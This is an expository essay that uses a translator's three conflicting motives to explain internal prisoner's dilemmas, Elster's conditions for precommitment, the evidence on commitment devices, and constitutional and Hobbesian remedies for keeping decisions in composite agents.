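# Constitutional precommitment and self-enforcing political institutions as models of how a composite agent governs itself

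## A divided agent and the problem of keeping its decisions

A composite agent makes choices through the interaction of several subagents. These are lasting parts of the agent that have partly different aims and some influence over what the whole does. A firm with a sales department and a finance department is a composite agent, and so is a coalition government. Some philosophers and economists describe a single person in the same way.

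Composite agents have trouble keeping decisions. A decision that suits every part on Sunday can conflict with one part's aims by Tuesday, and that part may by then be able to undo it. States have the same problem. A parliament that borrows today needs lenders to believe that a later parliament will repay, even though defaulting might be cheaper. States have tried many remedies, including written constitutions, divided powers, fixed procedures and rules for amending the rules, and political theorists have studied when these hold and when they fail. Their work may offer models for how an agent with many parts could govern itself.

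### Three subagents in one person

Suppose that three subagents steer Ruth, a translator who works from home. Work cares about finishing the manuscript early and well, Health cares about sleep and a long swim, and Company cares about evenings with friends. Work tends to get its way late at night, Health in the early morning, and Company from about six in the evening, when messages start to arrive. These hours matter because a subagent with aims but no control over anything could not break a decision. For now, the example requires only that Ruth has motives that persist, conflict and take turns controlling what she does, whether or not parts of a mind count as agents, which some people doubt.

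On Sunday Ruth decides to stop work at eleven every night, to be back from the pool by nine, and to see friends on Wednesday and Saturday. All three subagents prefer this plan to the week before, when she worked until two, swam through half the next morning to recover, and cancelled on her friends twice. But at eleven on Tuesday the chapter is going well, and she is tempted to keep working.

Ruth now has a commitment problem. She does better if she can settle in advance what she will do, but part of her will predictably prefer to do something else and has the power to do it. This is different from making a mistake or changing her mind. If Ruth had chosen her hours thinking the manuscript was due in June when it was due in May, learning the right date would have let her correct the plan. If the publisher brings the deadline forward and all three subagents would now choose longer nights, she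 can revise the plan and no part of her has cause to complain. On an ordinary Tuesday, neither has happened. Ruth knew on Sunday that Work would want to go on, and she knows on Tuesday that her week goes better if it stops, so more information would not help her.

In practice, real revisions and breaches are harder to tell apart. Work can nearly always find a new fact (this chapter is exceptional, the editor sounded impatient) and present a breach as a change of mind. An arrangement that allows revisions but prevents breaches therefore needs a way to distinguish them, and the subagent that wants the breach is a poor judge of the difference.

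It is also puzzling why a rational agent would want to commit itself at all. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou writes that commitment can look redundant if the agent prefers the option anyway, and irrational if it does not. Her answer is that some benefits of cooperation and self-control are open only to an agent that can commit to an option it will disprefer. Standard decision theory leaves little room for this. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, explains that the theory treats a person as a series of "transient agents", one for each moment of choice, each considering only what it should do now. An earlier agent's resolution then carries no weight with later ones. The earlier agent can only precommit, which means acting now to remove a later option, or make it less attractive, because it expects a later agent to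 choose that option wrongly.

### Kavka's internal prisoner's dilemma

Most theorists would expect this sort of trouble more readily in a committee than in a person. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, described that expectation as commonplace and traced part of its appeal to a well-known result. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility on a single scale, fixed except for its zero point and unit. Her choices then seem to reveal what she values, whereas a committee's values are harder to infer from its choices when its members want different things.

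*Multiple Utility Concepts* (Musialik and Musialik 2019) reconstructs Kavka's case against the contrast. A person usually ranks her options by several criteria, and one option is plainly best only when all the criteria give the same ranking. Conventional theory handles the other cases by weighting the criteria and adding up the results. Kavka agreed that choice depends on the separate rankings, but he held that people do not always weigh the criteria. Sometimes, he argued, the choice is the outcome of a game between subagents, each of which maximises one value, so it depends on the rules of the game as well as on the rankings. He called this the Interacting Subagents account and meant it as a generalisation of the usual one. His examples include an internal prisoner's dilemma.

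The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both confess than when both stay silent. Ruth's version needs only Work and Health. Their deal is that Work stops at eleven and Health is out of the pool by nine. The numbers give the payoff to Work and then to Health:

| | Health keeps the deal | Health breaks it |
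|---|---|---|
| **Work keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Work breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Health keeps the deal, Work gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If Health breaks the deal, Work gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Work does better by breaking the deal in both cases, and so does Health, so they both break it and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls these payoffs the temptation T (4), the reward R (3), the punishment P (1) and the sucker's payoff S (0), where T > R > P > S. Taking turns at cheating would not help, since a subagent that alternates between 4 and 0 averages 2, less than the 3 it would get if both kept the deal.

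No set of positive weights on Work's and Health's payoffs could explain what Ruth ends up doing, because 3 for each always gives a higher weighted total than 1 for each. An observer who inferred her values from her late nights and lost mornings would get them wrong, and in this sense her choice is as problematic as a committee's. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, an essay on how a collection of subagents can behave consistently, roughly describes coherence as switching to a better strategy once one becomes aware of it. Ruth does not do this, even though neither subagent has reasoned badly.

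The dilemma also survives if the two payoffs have no common measure. Multiplying all of Health's numbers by a hundred does not affect the reasoning, because each step compares Work's payoffs only with Work's and Health's only with Health's. Musialik and Musialik consider this the main merit of the account and suspect that Kavka did not notice it. Theories that weigh one value against another need a common scale, and it is far from clear that sleep and a well-written chapter share one.

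Moving at different times doesn't help Work and Health either. By morning, Health knows how late Work stayed up, and it does better by breaking the deal in either case: it gets 4 rather than 3 if Work kept the deal, and 1 rather than 0 if Work broke it. Work can foresee this at eleven the night before, so it keeps typing to get 1 rather than 0. Gold finds the same pattern in David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because neither expects help in return, and both lose their harvests.

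Adding Company makes it a dilemma for three. Gold describes a standard experiment in which players pay money into a common account, the experimenter multiplies the sum, and all players share the result equally. In Ruth's case, each subagent can give up one hour a week of its own time for cooking, laundry and bills. If every hour given produces two hours' worth of benefit, shared equally among the three, a subagent gets back only two thirds of an hour from the hour it gives. Each ends up with 2 hours if all three give and 1 if none does. But a subagent that holds back while the others give ends up with 2⅓, so each holds back and the chores don't get done.

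### Whether the dilemma is real

Moreh's *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?* (1993), a comment on the article, questioned the idea, and Kavka's *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated* (1993) defended it in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. Apart from that exchange, Ruth's case is open to objection at several points.

One objection comes from Musialik and Musialik, who on the whole favour the approach but argue that a theory of choice can hardly rest on payoff tables assumed for the occasion. The table above does at least follow from simpler assumptions. Suppose each subagent starts at 1, and restraint takes 1 from the subagent that exercises it and gives the other 3. Then mutual restraint yields 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 for each, a lone breaker gets 1 + 3 = 4, and its victim gets 1 − 1 = 0. More generally, there is a dilemma whenever restraint leaves the subagent that exercises it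 worse off and benefits the other by more than that loss. Late nights that ruin the next day's swim and long swims that take up the working morning plausibly fit this pattern, but somebody would have to check whether they do in Ruth's case.

Work and Health share one body and one future, so arguably they ought to care about each other, and enough care would dissolve the dilemma. Suppose for the moment that their payoffs can be put on one scale, and that each subagent counts a unit of the other's payoff as worth a fraction *a* of its own. A subagent that keeps the deal gives up 1 and gives the other 3, which it values at 3*a*, so each keeps the deal if *a* is above one third. Gold similarly notes that a person's successive selves may care about one another, but that a dilemma is still likely as long as each gives itself more weight than the rest. Even complete goodwill doesn't always prevent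 a dilemma. Andreou borrows from Peter Vanderschraaf the case of shipwrecked angels with a single biscuit, each of whom leaves all of it to the others, so that everybody starves. The angels are perfectly selfless, but each aims at the good of everyone except itself, and this difference in their ends is enough to create the problem.

A harder difficulty is probably that a person performs one act at a time, whereas two prisoners give separate answers, so some rule has to combine the subagents' choices into a single act. *The prisoners may be in two minds* puts an altruistic and a mercenary player inside each prisoner and assumes that the prisoner informs on his accomplice if either inner player chooses to. Ruth's subagents avoid the clash because each controls different hours. When two motives compete over the same act at the same moment, the outcome depends on the rule that combines them as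 well as on the table.

Much of the literature puts the dilemma between earlier and later selves instead. Gold's example is a smoker who most prefers to smoke today and give up from tomorrow. Tomorrow's self will prefer the same plan, so she never gives up. Ainslie and Monterosso likewise trace the will to a dilemma-like relation among successive motivational states. Those selves share their tastes and differ in which moment they favour, whereas Work and Health value different things and would still do so if Ruth were perfectly patient.

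### What it would take for the deal to hold

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no participant gains by departing alone. In the table above, mutual breach is the only equilibrium. *Who Are I (2021)* applies the idea to a single person, defining an equilibrium as a strategy that she has little incentive to abandon at any moment, given that she controls herself only briefly and expects her future selves to follow it.

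Enforcement attaches a penalty to breaking a deal so that a subagent does better by keeping it. Suppose a subagent loses 2 whenever it breaks the deal. If its partner keeps the deal, the subagent now gets 2 for breaking it, down from 4, and 3 for keeping it. If its partner breaks the deal, the subagent gets −1 for breaking it too and 0 for keeping it. Keeping the deal is now better in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 1. It is hard, though, to find someone inside Ruth to impose the penalty at eleven at night.

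A self-enforcing rule holds without outside penalties because everyone with the power to break it does better by keeping it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash observed in comments on an early report that players who meet repeatedly, with no fixed last meeting, can sustain cooperation if each threatens to break the deal forever once the other breaks it. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 3 in each round, while breaking it is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round. If *p* is the chance that each round is followed by another, keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total and breaking it is worth 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping it is at least as good when *p* is one third or more. At *p* = 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 30 and breaking it 13. At *p* = 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 and breaking it 4.25, so the players no longer have reason to cooperate.

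A self-enforcing rule can still be a bad one. If Work and Health both break the deal every day, neither gains by stopping alone, so permanent breach is just as stable as permanent restraint. Unlike trading partners, Work and Health also cannot escape this outcome by refusing to deal with each other. The encyclopedia describes a version of the game in which a player may decline to play and take a payoff between P and R. Mutual breach is not an equilibrium in that version, because each player would rather opt out.

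A constitution is a set of rules for who decides what, by which procedure and within which limits, and for how the members may change those rules. Ruth's constitution might give Work the day, Company two evenings and Health the early mornings, bar all three from the hours after eleven, and allow amendments only on Sundays. Writing this down changes none of the payoffs, so Work can still ignore it on Tuesday night.

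There are two broad ways to make such rules hold. One is to set a single ruler over the subagents, strong enough to punish any of them. Thomas Hobbes argued for this remedy in politics, starting from a condition without government. Mintoff notes in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation* that readers now commonly interpret that condition as a prisoner's dilemma. In Ruth, the ruler might be one overriding goal that decides every dispute. The other way is to spread the checks among the subagents, so that Health and Company can together penalize Work for a late night by more than the extra pages are worth to it. This needs no ruler, but Health and Company must each find the checking worthwhile.

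## Precommitment, and whether a constitution is an example of it

Ruth could also protect her Sunday plan by making a late night impossible, so that nobody has to punish one. On Sunday afternoon she asks her brother to set her computer to lock from eleven at night until six in the morning, with a password only he knows. At eleven on Tuesday, Work still wants to continue the chapter, but the computer locks.

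Political writers have long described constitutions similarly, as restraints that a people places on its own later choices. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the comparison much of its modern form in 1979, but withdrew most of it two decades later. His reasons depend on what counts as binding oneself.

### Elster's conditions

In Homer's story, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated him as someone who is weak and knows it, and who therefore reaches by a detour what a fully rational person would simply do. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, sets out five conditions that Elster placed on binding oneself. In slightly simpler words, they are:

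1. The agent carries out one decision now in order to make it more likely that it will carry out another decision later.
2. If the act changes the later set of options, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one.
3. The act sets up some causal process in the outside world.
4. The agent meets less resistance in binding itself now than it would meet later in making the right choice unaided.
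5. The agent binds itself by doing something, and not merely by omitting to do something.

Ruth's password meets all five conditions. She asks for it because she wants to stop at eleven, it takes an option away, and it works through a machine and her brother. Asking on a quiet Sunday is also far easier than stopping in the middle of a good chapter on Tuesday night. A power cut at eleven would stop her too, but she would not have arranged it, so it fails the first condition. A better mattress might tempt her to bed, but it adds an option without removing any, so it fails the second. A private vow to stop at eleven fails the third, because it has no effect outside her own head. Elster thought vows could sometimes work, but he expected little from them in someone who had already broken several.

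The third condition is the most disputable. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, objects that if only the rope matters, having decided gives Ulysses no reason to sail on. He thinks a plan can make it irrational to reopen a question without making it impossible to do so, which is roughly how personal rules are supposed to work. But a constitution is meant to bind people who may have no wish to honour the plan, so Elster's stricter notion is the natural starting point.

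Removing an option was only one of the methods on Elster's 1979 list. An agent can also change the rewards. A smoker who tells his friends he is giving up can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic comments if he does. The agent can work on his character, by strengthening his will or weakening the desire. He can also control what he learns. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning a civil war, burned letters that would have shown him who had sided with his enemy, because he did not want to risk becoming angry. Elster thought that removing options was usually infeasible or not worth the drawbacks, and that changing rewards and changing desires were probably the most important methods in practice.

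Elster's later article, *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), separates the reasons for precommitment from the techniques, and strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. Strategic precommitment is meant to influence other people's choices. A general who burns the bridge behind his army shows the enemy that his troops cannot retreat, and a government that accepts a ban on default reassures its lenders. Ruth's password looks nonstrategic, since she only wants to influence herself. But if she is a composite agent, the distinction is harder to make, because influencing herself may consist of one subagent influencing another.

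### What a lock is worth

Suppose an agent halves the value of anything it has to wait for, however long the wait. This is a simple version of hyperbolic discounting. The agent can have 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today it values these at 3 and 5, so it prefers to wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 6 will be available immediately and count in full, while the 10 will still be a day away and count as 5, so the agent will take the 6.

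An agent that foresees this expects to end up with something worth 3 to it today, when it could have something worth 5. It would therefore give up as much as 2 in value today to have someone remove the early option. Impatience alone does not produce this result. An agent that halved the value of a thing for every day of delay would be more impatient, but it would rank the options the same way on both days. The early option would be worth 3 against 2.5 today, and 6 against 5 tomorrow. The agent would take the 6 without regret and have no reason to want the early option removed.

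Locks become less attractive when the future is uncertain. Let *q* be the chance that the early option turns out to be worth 14 instead of 6. Without a lock, the agent takes the early option in either case. Today that option is worth 3 with probability 1 − *q* and 7 with probability *q*, for an expected value of 3 + 4*q*. With a lock, the agent gets the 10, which is worth 5 today. The lock therefore benefits the agent only if 3 + 4*q* is less than 5, which means *q* must be below one half. At *q* = 0.1, the lock is worth 1.6 to the agent. At *q* = 0.6, even a free lock would leave the agent 0.4 worse off.

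A penalty can do better than the lock. Suppose taking the early option carries a penalty of 2. The agent then waits when the early option is worth 6, because 4 is less than 5, and takes it when it is worth 14, because 12 is more than 5. In today's terms the arrangement is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 5 + *q*, which is more than the lock is worth whenever *q* is above zero. Any penalty between 1 and 9 would produce the same choices. A penalty below 1 leaves the agent worse off than having no device. At 0.5, for example, it still takes the 6 but keeps only 5.5, which is worth 2.75 today instead of 3.

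A third possibility is to give someone else the key, with instructions to open the lock only when the early option is worth 14. This arrangement is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 7*q*, or 5 + 2*q*, which is more than either of the others is worth. But it works only if the keyholder can tell whether the early option is worth 14 or 6, and tomorrow the agent will have reason to persuade him that it is worth 14 when it is worth only 6. Ruth's brother would face the same problem if she rang him at a quarter past eleven to say that the publisher had brought the deadline forward.

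### Whether commitment devices help people

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence on precommitment came from Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In one experiment, 60 students were asked to proofread three texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and were fined a dollar for each day they were late. A third of the students had a deadline each week, a third had a single deadline after three weeks, and the rest chose their own. The paper reported that students set themselves costly deadlines, and that these helped, though less than evenly spaced deadlines did.

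The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) had found, in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, that 18 of the 20 students in the single-deadline group had a "twin" who found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts. They concluded that someone had fabricated the data or severely tampered with them. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* examines the paper's other main experiment, on course grades, and identifies 13 final grades that departed from the course's formula, 12 of them in the direction that suited the hypothesis. Wertenbroch, the second author, had asked for the retraction in July, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

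In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants and doubled the pay and the fines. About nine in ten of those who could set binding deadlines did so for each task, but deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. They also describe experiments with worse results for deadlines. In one, Burger and colleagues (2011) paid students $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% finished when they could spread the hours as they liked, against about 40% when they also had to meet weekly targets. A deadline removes the option of working later, which is sometimes the better choice.

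Restrictions on withdrawing savings have worked better. In a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or a savings goal they had set themselves. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only added benefit. Even so, 202 clients (28.4%) opened one. After twelve months, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more among those who received the offer than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8. The researchers acknowledge that some of the effect may have come from labelling the money for a purpose.

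The bank's contract also dealt with the problem of the 14. It released the money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but only if the client presented a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter, so nobody had to judge whether the client's reason was good enough. No client used these exceptions in the first six months.

*When Commitment Fails*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a second Philippine trial, in which clients promised to deposit a fixed amount every week and chose the sum they would forfeit if they fell more than two deposits behind. Of the people who received the offer, 27% accepted. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, compared with 148 pesos for an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty they had set.

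John, in the research paper of the same title, explains how an overconfident agent can come to harm in this way. Using the numbers above, suppose the agent believes that tomorrow it will value the delayed 10 at 5.8, when it will in fact value it at 5. A penalty of 0.5 then looks sufficient, because it reduces the value of the early option to 5.5, which is less than 5.8. Keeping the penalty small also looks prudent, because the agent would have to incur it if the early option turned out to be worth 14. But tomorrow the agent will value the delayed 10 at less than 5.5, so it will give in and incur the penalty.

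People may also accept a commitment for reasons that have little to do with self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that committed them to going to the gym either more often or less often. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, which would be odd if they were all guarding against the same weakness. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency over time. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off overall.

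Wertenbroch, in his statement on the retraction, still regards the demand for precommitment as fairly robust. The take-up figures support this view, but they are weaker evidence of why people want precommitment. Elster's first condition requires that the agent restrict itself for the sake of its later choice, and someone can accept a restriction without having that purpose. The same problem arises when theorists infer from a country's constitution that its people meant to restrain themselves.

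### From Ulysses to the people

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster cites Spinoza as an early source for the comparison between personal and political self-binding. Spinoza wrote that kings usually instruct their judges to enforce the law even against the king, if he later commands something that violates it. Ministers who refuse such a command are still obeying him, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied to the mast. The comparison fits well because the same man gives the order and later tries to cancel it.

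Later writers applied the idea to a people instead of a king. The American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments", and Friedrich Hayek wrote of Peter sober binding Peter drunk. Elster made a more tentative suggestion in 1979, in about a paragraph. He thought a democracy in which voters could recall their representatives at any moment would keep reversing its plans, so periodic elections might be how the electorate protects itself from its own impulsiveness. Ruth does something similar when she lets herself change her plan only on Sundays.

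Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to bind itself for the future. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, starts from this remark and asks how a framework that people ratified two centuries ago can bind citizens who never agreed to it. His answer, as Kis (2009) reports it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that some restraints make self-government possible. A group of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has settled how to decide, and it cannot reach a decision if anyone may reopen that question at any time.

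Ruth's case shows what he means. At six on Wednesday, Company wants to go out and Work wants to stay in. They could take turns, toss a coin or let Health cast the deciding vote. But if they have to agree on the method first, each will hold out for the one that favours it tonight, and the evening will be over before they settle it. A standing rule that gives Company Wednesdays and Saturdays removes the option of arguing about the method every time, and it lets Ruth use the evening, either with friends or at her desk. On this account, a constitution is less like a rope than like the rules of grammar, which limit how people speak but let them say more to each other.

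Waldron, a legal philosopher and the best-known critic of the comparison, replied that this is not precommitment. Someone who binds himself wants to prevent a particular choice, such as swimming to the Sirens, whereas a people that adopts majority voting rules out no particular law, because any law that wins a majority will be valid. Kis disagrees. He argues that some procedures lead to good decisions more often than others, so choosing a better procedure is partly a way of blocking the bad decisions that a worse one would allow. This seems right for many real rules. For example, a rule that Work alone decides after ten at night is only a procedure, but Ruth can predict quite well what decisions it will produce.

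### Elster's retraction

In 2000, Elster rejected his earlier reading of elections: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He had treated a useful effect of periodic elections as their purpose, without evidence that any electorate had adopted them for that purpose. By his own first condition, then, periodic elections were not a case of binding oneself.

He also saw two problems with constitutions in general. The first is that they often bind other people. A constituent assembly writes the rules, and later governments and generations must live under them. Elster did not think a person faced the same problem. He accepted that a person is divided too, but held that one part is in charge and can plan against the impulses of the rest. Society, he wrote, "has neither an ego nor an id," and no group in it has a natural claim to speak for the whole.

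This contrast depends on a particular view of the person. In Kavka's view, choices result from a game between subagents, and none of Ruth's subagents is in charge of the others. Planning ahead doesn't set Health apart, since Work also plans ahead and is the only one of the three with a contract. If Ruth is made up in this way, Elster's doubts about societies apply to her as well, and one can't defend the analogy by pointing to how well self-binding works for individuals.

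The second problem is that constitutions may not bind at all. Ulysses could rely on his crew to keep him tied up, and Ruth can give her password to her brother, but a society has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. Elster allowed for partial exceptions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, but thought that even they could only make a breach more expensive. James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, had made a related point when he warned against trusting to "parchment barriers". A people that can amend its constitution has also kept the option it meant to remove, though that option is harder to use. But without an amendment procedure, the people would stay bound even when the early option was worth 14.

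Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too soon on the idea that a constitution is a precommitment. She argues that by 2000 he required a constitution to make breaches impossible. In 1979 he had thought this the less useful method, and had accepted changes in reward as genuine self-binding, as when the smoker tells his friends he is quitting. A constitution could likewise leave a government able to close a newspaper but ensure that doing so would lead to lawsuits, resignations and a worse result at the next election.

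The arithmetic supports her, since a penalty of 2 did everything the lock did and still left room for the exceptional case. So a constitution can bind a government even though the government can break it. But someone must impose the penalty reliably enough that the government expects it. The smoker's friends comment without being asked, and may enjoy doing so. Judges, voters and officials may have to take risks to impose their penalties, so Elster's question becomes what they have to gain.

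Rothwell's other reply is more radical. She argues that both of Elster's complaints assume that a real commitment must be chosen by the party it binds. She rejects this assumption, so she sees no objection to a constitution in the fact that it binds people who did not choose it. She may well be right that people have commitments they never chose. But much of the appeal of the Ulysses story is that he gave the order himself. If later generations gave no such order, defenders of their constitution must offer them another reason to accept it, such as what it does for them now.

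### Lasting disagreement

Waldron's main objection, again as Kis presents it, would apply even if constitutions bound perfectly. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and enchanted when he tries to cancel it, so the first order deserves more respect. When a people changes its mind, there is usually no such difference in lucidity.

Suppose 60% of citizens vote to entrench a rule so that only a two-thirds majority can repeal it. A generation later, 60% want to repeal it. They have thought about it as carefully as the first majority did, but they lose because they fall short of two-thirds. The rule's defenders have no grounds for calling the first vote the people's real will and the second a lapse. When citizens persistently disagree in good faith, entrenchment keeps one side's rule in force after that side has lost its majority.

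Waldron does not deny that peoples sometimes panic. But panics are short, so a compulsory delay before a new law takes effect would deal with them and leave later majorities in charge. He also finds it presumptuous to design a constitution on the assumption that majorities will prey on minorities whenever they can.

Waldron also objects to courts that strike down laws. The crew had exact orders, whereas a judge who applies a clause about equal treatment has to work out what it requires. He gives the example of a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend. If the drinker's child falls ill at midnight and nobody sober can drive, the friend has to decide what to do, and the drinker no longer controls the outcome. Rothwell replies that the drinker handed over the keys in order to lose control at midnight. That is a fair reply about the drinker, who chose the friend and told him what to do, but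 it is less convincing for citizens who neither chose their judges nor wrote the clauses those judges apply.

Kis agrees with Waldron that a constitution differs from the Ulysses case in both ways, but denies that this settles the matter. An elected parliament can also pass laws that most citizens oppose, and its members follow their own judgment rather than instructions. Waldron regards such a parliament as a form of self-government, so his two objections, if sound, would count against an institution he wants to keep. Kis thinks the answer depends on whether citizens ultimately control those they authorize, and whether the procedure tends to produce better decisions than the alternatives.

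Much then depends on what "better" means. Citizens who disagree about a law may still agree that facts and arguments bear on it, and that some procedures bring these out more reliably than others. This is less likely to help among subagents, because Work and Health want different things rather than holding rival opinions about a question that a good procedure could answer. A procedure that is better by Work's standards may be one that produces more pages.

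### Which Ulysses the crew should trust

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The man tied to the mast is their captain, and he is giving them an order.

The story makes this fairly easy for the crew. Ulysses told them in advance which later orders to ignore, and they can see from the ship where the danger begins and ends. In Spinoza's account he thanks them afterwards, so his judgment after the song agrees with his judgment before it. His first orders would not have deserved obedience merely because they came first. Verbeek compares a man who decides not to stop at a bar on his way home, though he knows he will want to once his friends call out to him, with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting and suspects that in a few years he won't. Both foresee a change in what they prefer. The man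 has reason to distrust his judgment at the door of the bar, but Mark has no reason to distrust his judgment at sixteen, because what is good for him will have changed by then, so he should leave the matter open.

None of this settles whether Ruth's brother should side with Work or with Health. Work's judgment at eleven on Tuesday night may be excellent, and the chapter may be going as well as Work thinks. Work cares about the same things all week and just has more control late at night. If the brother treats Ruth on Sunday as the true Ruth and Ruth on Tuesday as enchanted, he may only be favouring the subagents that had the most influence when she called him.

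The password alone helps Health and hurts Work. Without any restraint, Work and Health both break their deal and get 1 each. The password stops Work at eleven but doesn't limit Health's long mornings at the pool. Health then does best by breaking the deal, so it gets 4 and Work gets 0, which is less than Work got without the password. This is one subagent restraining another, even if we call it Ruth's self-control. If Ruth also switches to a pool membership that lets her swim only until nine, both subagents are restrained and get 3 each. On Sunday, each therefore has a reason to ask for the whole arrangement, including the part that restrains it.

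This suggests that we can judge a set of restraints by comparing what each subagent gets under the whole set with what it would get under none, without deciding which subagent is the real Ruth. The password fails this test on its own but passes when combined with the pool membership. Elster's point that constitutions bind others is then less damaging, because parties can bind one another in ways that benefit each of them. His complaint about generations doesn't apply to subagents either. A constitution's framers die and leave it to other people, whereas Work, Health and Company will all still be there next Sunday to decide whether to continue.

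An arrangement can pass the comparison and still be unfair. Suppose the membership lets Health swim as long as it likes on three days in every five, while the password stops Work every night. Work then averages 1.2 and Health 3.6. Both get more than the 1 they would each get without restraints, so both could accept, though Work would have cause to resent the terms. If Work and Company later outvoted Health and changed the terms, Waldron would ask why the earlier bargain deserves more respect than the later vote, a question the comparison does not settle.

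A composite agent may also have no one like the brother to rely on. He can hold the password because he is not one of the parties and is willing to take a phone call at a quarter past eleven. Without him, Ruth would be in the position that Elster described for societies, which have no outsider to hold them to their commitments. One of her own subagents would have to keep the password, and Work is the subagent in control late at night.

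## Hobbes's argument for a single enforcer

Whichever subagent keeps Ruth's password needs enough power to refuse the others, and the others need some protection against it. Thomas Hobbes doubted that people could have both. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that they should choose a strong enforcer and give up most of the protection. He called this enforcer the sovereign, a single authority that nobody else in the system can overrule or punish.

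### From promises to an absolute ruler

Hobbes begins with people who have no government. They can see that peace would suit them all and can promise to keep it. But nobody can safely keep such a promise while others may break theirs, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He asks why bees and ants manage without an enforcer, and answers that what is good for each of them is also good for the whole. People, however, compete for honour, and many think they could govern better than whoever is in charge. Work and Health would be in the same position as the bees and ants if each cared enough about the other's payoff.

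A temporary alliance does not solve the problem, because people who unite to win a war fall out once they no longer share an enemy. They need a lasting power over all of them, and they create it by an agreement among themselves. Each gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same.

The sovereign is not a party to this agreement and promises nothing. If he did make a promise and his subjects disagreed about whether he had kept it, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute, so they would have to fight over it.

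Hobbes rejects the idea of appointing a judge to hold the sovereign to the law in a later chapter, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*. He argues that a judge who can punish the sovereign is the real sovereign, so holding that judge to the law would take another judge, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out the choices for who decides whether the sovereign has overstepped his limits. If each subject decides, the subjects will disagree and may go to war. If a judge with limited powers decides, the same question arises about the judge. If a judge with unlimited powers decides, that judge holds the absolute power instead.

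The sovereign must also keep all his powers together. A ruler who gives away the army cannot carry out his judgments, Hobbes writes, and one who gives away the power to raise money cannot maintain an army. He blamed the civil war on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons each held a share of these powers. The sovereign could be a king, but an assembly that decided by majority would also do, provided that nobody stood above it.

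### How large the penalty must be

Each of Ruth's subagents gains 1 by breaking the deal, so a penalty of at least 1 for every breach is enough to raise both their payoffs from 1 to 3. If some breaches go unpunished, the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, must be at least 1. An enforcer that catches only a quarter of breaches therefore needs a penalty of at least 4.

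Enforcement benefits the subagents less when the enforcer makes mistakes. Suppose it catches half of all breaches but also punishes a quarter of the subagents that kept the deal. Keeping the deal then lowers the chance of punishment only from a half to a quarter, so the penalty must again be at least 4. With a penalty of 4, a subagent that always keeps the deal loses an average of 1 to wrongful punishment and ends up with 2, so it loses half the benefit of having an enforcer.

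The threat also removes a reason for striking first. *Hobbes's Social Contract* (2018), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains that someone who no longer expects an attack has less need to attack first, and that the other side can then relax too. If Work expects Health to be back from the pool by nine, it has less need to make up the lost morning by working late.

All this assumes that Hobbes was describing something like a prisoner's dilemma, which scholars still dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions two other readings, one in which people neglect their long-term interests and one in which pride and spite overrule their calmer judgment. A penalty deters people who weigh it against the gain, so it would be less reliable if either reading is right.

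### Who arms the enforcer

If agreements don't hold without a sovereign, it is hard to see how people could keep the agreement that creates one. The Pomona notes call it strange that Hobbes says so little about how promises produce actual force.

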